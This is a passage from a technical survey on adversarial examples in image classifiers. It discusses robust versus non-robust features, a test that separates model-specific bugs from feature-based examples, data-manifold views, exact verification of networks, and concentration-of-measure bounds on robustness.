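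The objection is valid against the formula. If every task has non-robust features, their existence cannot explain why only some classifiers are vulnerable. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes a related gap: adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one can produce a combination that meets the definition.

The experiment rules out that kind of combination as the explanation for its result. As Engstrom and colleagues point out, an attack on such a combination would reverse only the useless part. A network trained on the fixed-target set would then link the useful part to the wrong label and do badly on unaltered images. The experiment therefore provides a better criterion than the formula. A set of perturbations uses patterns in the data if a new network can learn from them to classify unaltered images correctly, even though the training labels are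 wrong.

### Patterns that only some training methods can use

Whether a feature is useful may depend on how a network learns. Ilyas and colleagues built two more versions of CIFAR-10. To make each image in the robust version, they altered an unrelated image until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it in nearly the same way as to a training image, then gave it the training image's label. They made the non-robust version the same way, but used an ordinarily trained network. Ordinary training on the two versions gave similar accuracy on unaltered images, 85.4% for the robust version and 87.7% for the non-robust one.

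Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, followed this procedure but added three training methods that do not use labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to recognise altered copies of the same image; in masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden parts of an image; and in diffusion training, it learns to remove added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal outputs and divided its accuracy by the same method's accuracy on the original images.

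On CIFAR-10, the lowest of these ratios across all the methods was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust version. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning rather than real features.

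This suggests that adversarial examples can have explanations other than a pattern in the data or a quirk of one model. It does not refute Ilyas and colleagues, who defined usefulness as correlation with the label, because a method that doesn't use labels is less likely to pick up a faint pattern that predicts them.

A pattern can also be an artefact, a regular effect that the world and the observer's instruments produce together. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, although the horn does not change. The drop is regular enough that anyone who understands it can use it to estimate the train's speed. Non-robust features might likewise be reproducible and predictive, but partly a product of how certain networks process images. One way to check is to study the same data with very different methods, because an artefact of one method is less likely to appear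 under the others. The results of Li and colleagues favour the artefact view by this test, though they compared only four methods.

Other evidence links non-robust features to what people see. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suspected that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. They trained networks on fixed-target sets and tested them on images altered so that only robust features were useful. The training had linked visible features to the wrong labels, so the networks should have scored below chance if the faint patterns had nothing to do with the visible ones. On CIFAR-10, they scored between 11.1% and 14.3% at the four nonzero robustness settings, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, they scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, about twice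 chance.

So some features that count as non-robust may be fragments of robust ones, and the line between the two is less sharp than the definitions suggest. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead points to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

### A test for a single adversarial example

Retraining on a whole set of perturbations cannot show whether one particular example uses features of the data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, proposed a test that can, based on whether other copies of the model react to the perturbation. It works as follows:

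1. Attack the model and keep each original x together with its successful adversarial example x'.
2. Train four further copies of the model, with the same design, data and training procedure but different random starting parameters.
3. Average the four copies' probabilities for each label, once for x and once for x'. Call the two resulting lists p and q.
4. Compute the Jensen-Shannon distance between p and q. If m is the average of the two lists, this is the square root of ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m). It is 0 when the lists are identical and grows as they diverge.
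5. Divide by the average distance for pairs of unaltered images, where one image has the original's label and the other has the label that the attacked model gives x'.

The division is necessary because confident models generally produce larger distances. Suppose the attacked model labels a perturbed image of a cat "dog". A result near 1 means the copies' answers changed about as much as they would if the cat were replaced with a real dog, so the perturbation changed features that the copies also use. A result near 0 means the copies' answers hardly changed, and the example is a bug of the attacked model.

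Crawford and colleagues applied the test to successful PGD examples on CIFAR-10, for an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The last three columns show the share of examples that count as bugs at cut-offs of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10.

| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy under attack | Below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
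| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5/255 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 29.8% | 42.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 26.1% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% |

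Bugs are common among attacks on the ordinary network at small radii but nearly absent at 8/255, the usual benchmark radius. Crawford and colleagues infer that bugs often need smaller perturbations than features do, and that PGD tends to use features once the radius is large enough to change them. The adversarially trained network shows the same trend at larger radii. At 8/255 it has a higher share of bugs than the ordinary network, though far fewer attacks on it succeed.

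These shares describe only the examples that PGD finds, and the shares among all existing examples may be very different. At the same radius of 8/255, Nakkiran's attack on a similar ordinary network succeeded 98.6% of the time, and almost none of its examples transferred. An ordinary network can therefore have a bug near almost every image even if PGD rarely finds one.

### Checking the test

If an attack changes real features, its effect should survive the small alterations that the network learned to ignore in training. Crawford and colleagues trained their network on images with random flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes, then applied the same alterations to adversarial examples made at a radius of 16/255. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept theirs 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% reverted to the original label.

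They also repeated the retraining experiment. Networks trained on non-transferring examples classified 11.3% of unaltered images correctly with random targets and 7.8% with fixed targets, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for networks trained on ordinary PGD examples. So the examples that don't transfer to the copies are also fragile, and a new network learns almost nothing useful from them.

The distinction may also help in choosing a defence. Sharpness-aware minimization is a training method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. It seems to remove bugs without making the features more robust. At a radius of 1/255, it raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs below the 0.01 cut-off from 23.1% to 0.5%. But the average ℓ∞ perturbation needed to change features stayed at 0.013 (about 3/255), compared with 0.051 (about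 13/255) for the adversarially trained network.

Both checks compare extreme cases, and many examples lie in between. Crawford and colleagues say that bugs and feature-based examples probably form a continuous spectrum, and that even an attack aimed at bugs may change some features. No cut-off is obviously right, and for the ordinary network at 1/255, changing the cut-off moves the share of examples classed as bugs from 23% to 64%. Reporting the distance itself is better than reporting only the label "bug" or "feature".

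The test also assumes that independently trained copies learn similar decision boundaries. This may fail for some designs and datasets, particularly if performance varies a lot between training runs. A perturbation that changes a real feature would then look like a bug if the copies had not learned that feature. Conversely, an artefact of the training method could look like a real feature, because all the copies share that method and may share its artefacts. Li and colleagues found poor transfer between methods, so a result near 1 shows that models trained in the same way share a weakness, but not that the pattern would be useful to every kind of learner.

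### On and off the data manifold

A competing classification sorts adversarial examples by whether the altered input is still the kind that occurs naturally. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like noise, and natural images make up only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers often picture this part as a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An adversarial example is on-manifold if it lies on this surface and off-manifold if it doesn't.

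Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, define an on-manifold adversarial example as a perturbed version of an input x that the classifier mislabels even though the original label is still the most probable under the data distribution. To study such cases with a known manifold, they generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. The letter, the font and a few numbers describing the transformation determine all 784 pixels of each image.

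For an ordinary attack, they ran PGD on the pixels, then searched for the natural image closest to each result, keeping the letter and font fixed. The closest image was almost always the original, which means the perturbation had left the manifold nearly at right angles. For an on-manifold attack, they changed the numbers from which the image was generated and produced a new image, so the result was a slightly different but genuine letter. On-manifold adversarial examples exist, but they were much harder to find.

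As the number of training images grew, the on-manifold attack's success rate fell along with the error rate on unaltered test images. The ordinary attack's success rate hardly changed unless the network had adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary errors on inputs that could have occurred naturally. They differ from other errors mainly in that an attacker searched for them.

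Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that people can perceive on-manifold changes but not off-manifold ones. They attribute off-manifold attacks to the gap between the dimension of the data and that of the surrounding space. For two-layer networks, they prove that this gap does not affect accuracy on natural inputs but makes an ordinarily trained network more vulnerable to off-manifold changes.

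Off-manifold examples can look like bugs. Nakkiran pictures the gradient as an on-manifold part that carries features and a random off-manifold part. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) attributes failed transfer to attacks that drift off the manifold and exploit artefacts of one model.

The two divisions do not have to match. In the two-pixel task, the natural images are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the line through them can serve as the manifold. Changing a cat's faint pixel from 0.1 to −0.1 moves the image off the manifold to (1, −0.1), in a direction about 6 degrees from perpendicular to the line. Yet the change reverses a feature that predicts the label perfectly, and every classifier that relies on the faint pixel will make the same error. The faint pixel's new value is normal for a dog but never occurs with a cat's bold pixel.

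The same may be true of photographs. An image in the fixed-target set combines a visible cat with faint patterns typical of a deer, and perhaps no natural image contains both. The image would then be off the manifold, but a network could still learn about deer from it. Conversely, an on-manifold error can be specific to one trained model, because two networks with the same overall accuracy can misclassify different images.

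The manifold division is hard to apply mainly because nobody knows the manifold of real photographs. For handwritten characters, clothes and faces, Stutz and colleagues had to approximate it with generative models, networks that learn to produce new images. For faces, most of the supposedly on-manifold examples were not very realistic. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses a set that is easier to check, a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, which contains every input that the network assigns to that class with, for example, more than 90% confidence. But this set can include images that look like noise to people, so membership in it does not show that an input is natural. The four-copy test does not require knowing the manifold, but it does require the unaltered original as well as the altered image, the training data, and enough computing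 power to train the model four more times. It therefore cannot classify a suspicious photograph whose original is unknown.

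## Exact conditions for a given classifier

For a linear classifier, one can calculate exactly which inputs an attacker can flip. Such a classifier multiplies each number xᵢ in the input by a fixed weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. With two labels, the sign of the score decides the label. An attacker who may change each number by at most ε can flip the label if and only if

|w·x| ≤ ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

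This ignores ties, where the score is exactly zero, and limits on pixel values.

A perturbation δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. No δᵢ is larger than ε in absolute value, so the total change can't exceed the right-hand side. If the score is further from zero than that, no permitted perturbation flips the label, so the condition is necessary. It is also sufficient, because an attacker can achieve this maximum change by moving every number in the input by ε in whichever direction pushes the score towards the other label. The fast gradient sign method does exactly this to a linear classifier.

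A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose every weight is 1 or −1 and ε is 8/255. The reach is 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. If the inputs are independent and spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, each has a variance of 1/12, so the score has a standard deviation of √(3,072/12) = 16. The reach is six times that, so the attacker can flip all but about two inputs in a billion. Flipping an input with a score of 16 requires changing each number by only about 1.3/255.

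Random noise spread evenly between −8/255 and 8/255 has a much smaller effect. It typically moves the score by about 1, because most of the changes cancel out, and it flips about 2% of inputs. Pixel values also have limits, so one that is already near 0.5 can't rise by the full ε, but this only reduces the reach from about 96 to about 95.

The result depends on the assumption of independent inputs. Suppose instead that every number were shifted by 0.1, in the direction of its weight for one class and against it for the other. The scores would then cluster around 307 and −307, much farther from zero than the attacker can move them. So a large number of inputs is not enough to make a linear classifier vulnerable.

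### When the ground truth is linear too

The condition establishes when the label can flip, which is the prediction-change definition, but not whether the new label is wrong. If the true label in the example is also the sign of w·x, the classifier never makes a mistake, so every flip is correct.

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, bring in the ground truth. Like Suggala and colleagues, they require the classifier to be right about x and wrong about x', with the same true label for both. They also let the ground truth label an input as irrelevant, for example if it is pure noise. They then take the case where both boundaries are flat and measure distance in ℓ2. Let m be the distance from x to the classifier's boundary, M the distance from x to the true boundary, and θ the angle between the two sets of weights. If the classifier is right about x, an adversarial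 example just over m away exists whenever

M > m · |cos θ|

The attacker takes the shortest route across the classifier's boundary. This moves the input by only m · |cos θ| towards the true boundary, so the true label stays the same.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, natural inputs have the form (t, 0), with t between −1 and 1, and the true label is the sign of the first coordinate. The classifier predicts the sign of a score, which is the second coordinate plus 0.1 times the first. It labels every natural input correctly, except for the tie at t = 0. But changing (1, 0) to (1, −0.11) makes the score negative without affecting the true label. Every other natural input with t ≠ 0 also has an adversarial example, about a tenth as far away as the true boundary.

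A classifier that is right about all natural inputs can still have adversarial examples, unless every relevant input can occur naturally, in which case the classifier agrees with the ground truth on all of them. Mistakes on natural inputs don't guarantee adversarial examples either, because the misclassified inputs may all be further than the perturbation radius from any correctly classified input of the same class.

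The inequality is sufficient but not necessary for an adversarial example to exist. When it fails, the shortest perturbation that crosses the classifier's boundary also crosses the true boundary, but a longer perturbation in a different direction may still end between the two boundaries. For ℓ∞ perturbations, linear programming, a fast method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, can determine whether an adversarial example exists.

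### Checking a neural network exactly

Many neural networks are piecewise linear because they are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network is a single linear function on all inputs that turn the same units on and off, so we can use linear programming to check whether any of those inputs within the radius changes the label. Checking every on/off pattern gives an exact answer.

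However, a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A proposed adversarial example is easy to confirm by running the network on it, but no known method can, in every case, efficiently find one or prove that none exists.

Many cases are easier than the worst one. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, lets some units break the ReLU rule while it looks for a solution, then repairs them one at a time. It considers "on" and "off" separately only for units that require it. They ran it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allows about 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns. They proved, for example, that the networks always output "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and that small perturbations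 of certain inputs never change the advice.

Faster tests can prove that an input is safe, but they aren't exact. Petersen and Zech describe one that computes a lower and an upper limit for each unit, layer by layer, for all inputs within the radius. It takes about as much computation as running the network. If the limits on the final score are both positive or both negative, the label can't change. But the limits may be too loose to prove that a safe input is safe. Suppose the score is a − b + 1, where a and b can each be anything from 0 to 2 but are always equal. The score is always 1, but limits computed separately for a and b give a range from −1 to 3.

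Modern verifiers start with tighter versions of such limits and split the problem into cases where the limits don't settle it. Thirteen of them competed in 2026 in an annual contest described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, works in this way. These are some of the networks that the contest used:

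| Task | Parameters | What the verifier had to check |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Safety properties with 5 inputs |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | ℓ∞ changes of up to 1/255, 100 seconds per image |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5 million to 3.8 million | Robustness around single images, 100 seconds per image |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 input values |

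The contest can include problems that the tools cannot solve, since a verifier that runs out of time gives no answer. The vision transformers, a newer network design, show how quickly the difficulty grows. Their designers cut them down to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The radius is also an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10. However, the designers removed images that were easy to attack or to verify, so the remaining cases are harder than average for networks of this size.

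Rounding is also a problem. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but a computer running the network rounds at every step, so two programs can give different labels to an input very close to the boundary. The organisers deal with this by running each proposed counterexample on a fixed version of standard software. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes the results reproducible but can't settle borderline cases for every implementation.

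A verifier's proof covers one input and one radius, so estimating adversarial risk requires running the verifier on many inputs. The proof shows only that the classifier's label stays the same within that radius. When the radius is large, as with the MNIST classifier proven robust at 0.4, the correct label may change within it.

### An if-and-only-if theorem for all classifiers

A verifier can check whether one network is robust around one image, but it can't identify what robust classifiers have in common. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) proposed a necessary and sufficient condition for robustness that was meant to identify what they share.

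One definition uses an oracle, such as a person, to supply the ground truth. Two inputs form an adversarial pair if the oracle gives them the same label and finds them similar, but the classifier gives them different labels. The classifier must then be wrong about at least one of the two.

Similarity here depends on features. Wang and colleagues split the classifier into a part that extracts features from the input and a simple rule that turns the features into a label. They split the oracle in the same way. This gives two ways to measure how far apart x and x' are:

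- d_h(x, x') is the distance between the features that the classifier extracts.
- d_c(x, x') is the distance between the features that the oracle extracts.

Both are pseudometrics, which are like ordinary distances except that two different inputs can be at distance zero. For example, someone reading a digit ignores the background, so d_c is zero for two images that differ only in the background.

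Their Theorem 4.4 states that a classifier is "strong-robust" if and only if d_h gives a finer topology than d_c. A topology records which inputs count as arbitrarily close to each other. Wang and colleagues spell the condition out with two small thresholds:

if d_c(x, x') < δ_c, then d_h(x, x') < δ_h

Inputs that look alike to the oracle must also look alike to the classifier. The theorem assumes that the classifier is continuous almost everywhere, which they take to mean that inputs less than δ_h apart get the same label with probability 1. They derive four cases:

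| Features the classifier uses | Strong-robust? | Can it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Some unnecessary ones, but not all the necessary ones | No | No |
| All the necessary ones and some unnecessary ones | No | Yes |
| Exactly the oracle's features | Yes | Yes |
| Only some of the oracle's features | Yes | No |

The idea behind the second row is sensible. A spammer can add words in a font too small to read, and a filter that counts those words will react to something the reader never sees. Some malware detectors check whether a PDF contains a long comment section, which has nothing to do with whether the file is malicious.

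### Why the theorem fails

The condition is not necessary. The proof of necessity assumes that inputs with very different features get different labels, but continuity only guarantees that inputs with similar features get the same label. A classifier that extracts a hundred irrelevant features and then always answers "3" violates the condition, yet no attacker can change its answer. Wang and colleagues mention that a constant classifier is strong-robust, though useless.

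One could count only features that affect the label, but taken to its limit, this makes the label itself the classifier's only feature. The theorem is then true, but it only amounts to the claim that a classifier is robust if it gives the same label to inputs that look alike to the oracle, which is roughly the definition of "robust".

The condition is also not sufficient. In the worked example, x is a single number between −1 and 1, the true boundary is at 0, and the classifier's boundary is at 0.1. The classifier and the oracle both use x as their feature, so the example belongs in the third row of the table. But the classifier gives 0.09 and 0.12 different labels, although they have the same true label. If inputs within 0.05 of each other count as close, this happens to about 1.3% of the close pairs that share a true label, while the theorem implies 0%. The mistake is to use one δ_h for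 every input. Each input that isn't on the boundary has some neighbourhood in which the label is constant, but these neighbourhoods become arbitrarily small near the boundary.

The same example also refutes their conclusion that a continuous classifier is either strong-robust or not robust at all. If that were true, the probability that a close pair gets the same label would be 0 or 1, but in this example it is 0.987.

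That probability is also a poor measure of robustness, because attackers don't choose neighbours at random. In the linear example with 3,072 input dimensions, only about 2% of random neighbours within 8/255 get a different label, but almost every input has at least one neighbour that does.

The topological wording causes two more problems. First, Wang and colleagues' appendix defines a finer topology as one that makes more distinctions. By that definition, a classifier with an unnecessary feature has a finer topology than the oracle, so the theorem as worded implies that the classifier is robust. Their formula with thresholds and their table imply the opposite. Second, a topology depends only on what happens as distances shrink towards zero. Multiplying every distance by 1,000 leaves the topology unchanged but could easily break the condition with fixed thresholds, so no purely topological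 condition can settle whether a classifier has adversarial examples within 8/255.

This is why their corollary that "norm doesn't matter" is misleading. It states that a classifier is strong-robust if it has the same features as the oracle and both measure distance with a norm, even if the norms differ. All norms on a list of n numbers give the same topology, but they can give very different distances. For example, ℓ2 distance can be up to √n times as large as ℓ∞ distance, which is a factor of about 55 for 3,072 numbers. In the linear example, replacing an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 with an ℓ2 radius of the same size reduces the attacker's reach from 96 to about 1.7, and the share of inputs the attacker can flip from nearly all to about 9%.

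The claim about unnecessary features also needs a qualification, because an unnecessary feature is dangerous only if the attacker can change it enough, given its weight, to flip the label. For example, if a classifier's score is a + 0.1b, where a is always 1 or −1 and the irrelevant b stays between −1 and 1, changing b can never flip the label.

Even a corrected theorem would be hard to apply to photographs, because nobody can measure the features that people use. Wang and colleagues point to research on the visual cortex, but concede that d_c is usually unavailable and that most studies use a norm on pixels instead. PDF malware is easier because a sandbox can open the file on a virtual machine and record what the file does, which provides a slow but usable oracle.

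A weaker statement holds for a single input x. If every x' that the oracle considers similar to x is less than δ_h from x in the classifier's feature space, and x is at least δ_h from the classifier's boundary there, then the classifier gives every such x' the same label as x. This condition adds the margin that the theorem lacks. It is sufficient but not necessary, like the layer-by-layer bound that Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet.

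### Conditions for an ideal model that can express doubt

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, seek only sufficient conditions, and they consider models that can give uncertain predictions. They count an input as adversarial only if the model classifies it confidently. Such an input may be a meaningless image far from the training data, or a slightly perturbed image that the model confidently classifies differently from the original.

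An ordinary neural network has one setting of its parameters, while a Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many settings, weighted by how probable each is given the training data. Their predictions agree for inputs near the training data but may disagree for inputs far from it. When they disagree and there are two possible labels, the average is close to 50% for each.

Their ideal model has to meet two conditions:

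- It gives every training example its correct label with probability 1, and its answer stays the same under every transformation that preserves the true label, such as shifting a digit.
- Around each training example and its transformed versions, there is a ball in which the model is confident. Everywhere outside these balls, it is uncertain.

If "confident" means a probability above 90%, for example, the proof is short. An input inside a ball gets the same label as the example at the centre. An input outside all the balls gets no confident answer, so it can't be adversarial.

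The first condition prevents the model from being robust merely by rejecting everything it has not seen before. If two concentric spheres have different labels and rotating the input never changes the model's answer, one training example from each sphere is enough to cover both spheres.

The proof treats every input inside a ball as correctly labelled, although the ball's size depends on the model's confidence, not the true label. If the true label changes within a ball, the model is confidently wrong on some inputs there. The conditions therefore rule out adversarial examples only if each ball is small enough that the true label stays the same throughout.

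Gal and Smith stress that they have not proved that such a model exists. They approximated one with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to average over parameter settings, then attacked both this approximation and an ordinary network. The table shows how often the attacks changed each network's label.

| Largest change per pixel | Bayesian, attacked | Bayesian, random noise | Ordinary, attacked | Ordinary, random noise |
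|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 97% | 3% |

On the Bayesian network, the attack did only a little better than noise. The network's uncertainty also rose as the images changed, so many of the new labels were probably not confident. This fits the theory, but Gal and Smith tried only one attack here. It followed a gradient from a different parameter setting at each step, which may have weakened it.

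Dropout, an approximation that randomly switches units off and needs less computation, can fail where it breaks the second condition. It left "holes" where the model was confident far from any training data. Gal and Smith used these holes to find meaningless images that the model labelled with confidence, without needing its gradients. Averaging several dropout networks closed some of the holes.

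### Would a precise definition be a defence?

All of these conditions raise what *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) calls a paradox of sorts. A definition precise enough to identify adversarial examples could be used to reject every one of them, which would be a perfect defence. Since no perfect defence is known, perhaps no precise definition is possible.

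A definition can be precise without giving us a way to apply it, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Bell's own definition requires an input with a known true label and a nearby input that the classifier labels differently. A defender who receives a suspicious image has neither the original nor its label. A defender who could compute the true label of any image wouldn't need the classifier, except perhaps for speed, as with the PDF sandbox.

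The first half of the puzzle does hold, in the sense that reliable recognition would be a defence. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a version of this. A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at radius ε around x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels everything within ε of x. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2:

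1. Run the detector on the input, and use its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the input, search within ε/2 for another input that it accepts, and use that label.

If an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, the search will succeed because x itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε from x, so the detector labels it correctly.

The search may take far too long to be practical, but the result is still useful for checking published claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than any known at the time. Researchers, including Tramèr, had already broken many of these detectors.

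The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a detector for radius ε by rejecting every input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. For a linear classifier, these are exactly the inputs where |w·x| ≤ (ε/2) · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), so the detector doesn't need to search for neighbours. But in the example with 3,072 input dimensions and ε = 8/255, it would reject every input with a score between about −48 and 48, which includes 99.7% of the unaltered inputs.

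## Conditions on the data for a robust classifier to exist

A proof about one network doesn't show whether a better one could exist. To determine whether every classifier for a task must have adversarial examples, we need a condition on the data alone, that is, on where the natural inputs of each class lie and how close together they are. Theorists have found some conditions under which no classifier can be robust, and others under which at least one is.

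### Concentration of measure

The impossibility results rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. In a distribution with this property, almost every point lies close to any set that holds at least half of the probability.

Among all strings of 10,000 bits, most members of a large set lie near its edge. The number of 1s in a random string averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so about 99% of strings have no more than 5,117. About half of all strings have at most 5,000 1s, and flipping up to 117 bits, or 1.2% of the string, is enough to move 99% of all strings into this set. The same holds for any other set containing half the strings. The strings outside the set are also about half of the total, so nearly every string in the set is within 117 flips of leaving it.

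High dimension alone does not guarantee this. If the only possible strings were one of 10,000 0s and one of 10,000 1s, turning one into the other would require flipping all 10,000 bits.

Diochnos and colleagues use concentration of measure to limit every classifier of random bit strings. For 10,000 bits and an ordinary error rate of 1%, the argument runs as follows:

1. The error region contains 1% of all strings and may have any shape.
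2. By an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how little a set of a given size can grow when one adds its neighbours, the slowest-growing sets are balls. The strings with at most k 1s form such a ball.
3. A ball with 1% of the strings consists of those with at most about 4,883 1s, since that number is 2.33 standard deviations below the average.
4. Adding every string within 117 flips extends this ball to strings with up to 5,000 1s, which is half of them. Any other error region grows at least as much.

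An attacker who may flip 117 bits can therefore raise the error-region risk from 1% to at least 50%. For large n, raising it from μ to μ' takes at most about

√n · (z(μ') − z(μ)) / 2

flips, where z(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a normal distribution has a share p below it. This gives 1.17√n flips to get from 1% to 50%, and 2.34√n to get from 1% to 99%. A weaker bound of 1.52√n for reaching 50% holds for every n. Better accuracy helps surprisingly little. If the classifier errs on only one string in a million, 238 flips out of 10,000 are still enough to reach 50%.

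The bound applies to every task on such strings, but only if the classifier makes some errors to begin with, so it doesn't limit a perfect classifier. It also assumes that the strings are uniformly random. Random pixels look like static, and Diochnos and colleagues say that neither their result nor the other limits proved by then cover the distributions that produce images or voices.

### Limits on spheres and in cubes

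Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, prove limits that hold even for perfect classifiers, because they use the corrupted-instance definition. In their simplest theorem, the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the attacker moves them along its surface. Choose a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere. Let V be the class's highest density, relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. Then the probability that a random input from this class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within ε, is at least

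1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

The proof uses the fact that the inputs without this label cover at least half of the sphere. By concentration of measure, almost every point is therefore within ε of one of them. An input can be safe only in the tiny area that remains, and the share of the class's probability in that area is at most V times the share of the sphere that the area covers.

With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.1 (an angle of about 6 degrees), that area is about one part in 7.4 million. If two classes each spread evenly over half of the sphere, V is 2 and practically every input is vulnerable. The theorem covers every way of labelling the sphere, including the correct one, so a classifier with the right boundary is just as vulnerable. The attacker can nearly always push the input into the other half, where its true label is different. Truth proximity fails in this case, and the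 radius is too large for the task.

For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar bound in a cube. Under the ℓ2 norm, the probability is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the class's highest density. The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected from the proof. The bound does not depend on n, although the cube's diagonal grows as √n. An ℓ2 change of 2 is therefore small compared with the diagonal of 55 in 3,072 dimensions, but for a class spread evenly over half the cube, it is enough to defeat all but about one input in 1.8 million.

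The bound is much weaker under the ℓ∞ norm. At the usual radius of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number for every class, so it guarantees nothing. For a class spread evenly over half the cube, a tighter version guarantees only that at least 6.3% of inputs are vulnerable. This can't be improved, because if the true label depends only on whether the first pixel is brighter than 0.5, a classifier that checks that pixel is vulnerable on exactly 6.3% of inputs. Evenly spread data in high dimension therefore does not force widespread ℓ∞ vulnerability.

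### When the bounds have force

These theorems require classes that spread widely. In high dimension, even a slight narrowing makes their bounds useless. For example, if the two classes fill the halves of a cube with sides of 0.995 instead of 1, then in 3,072 dimensions the cube's volume is almost five million times smaller. The density is therefore almost five million times higher, and the ℓ2 bound at radius 2 drops below zero.

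But shrinking every distance by half a percent makes the classes no harder to confuse, so an empty bound does not imply that a robust classifier exists. Several later papers rely on showing that natural images escape the bound, which is much weaker evidence for the existence of a robust classifier than it looks.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether higher dimension by itself makes classifiers more vulnerable. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. Ordinarily trained networks were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but the theoretical limit on robustness did not get worse. Every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable with some probability at ℓ2 radius ε if and only if every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable with that probability at radius bε. This is because a classifier can first average each block,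 which divides the ℓ2 size of any perturbation by at least b. Enlarging the digits also multiplies their own ℓ2 size by b, so the radius stays the same relative to the size of the digits.

Adversarially trained networks matched this prediction. The width of the curve of vulnerability against radius doubled from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 digits, and doubled again at 112 × 112. The weakness of the ordinary networks therefore came from their training, not from the data.

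The 56 × 56 digit images have 3,136 pixel values each and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, yet networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the data, because photographs vary more than digits and their classes are probably more spread out. This explanation is plausible, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody knows the densities needed to apply the theorem. Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title ill-posed, since the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

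### A robust classifier requires small safe sets

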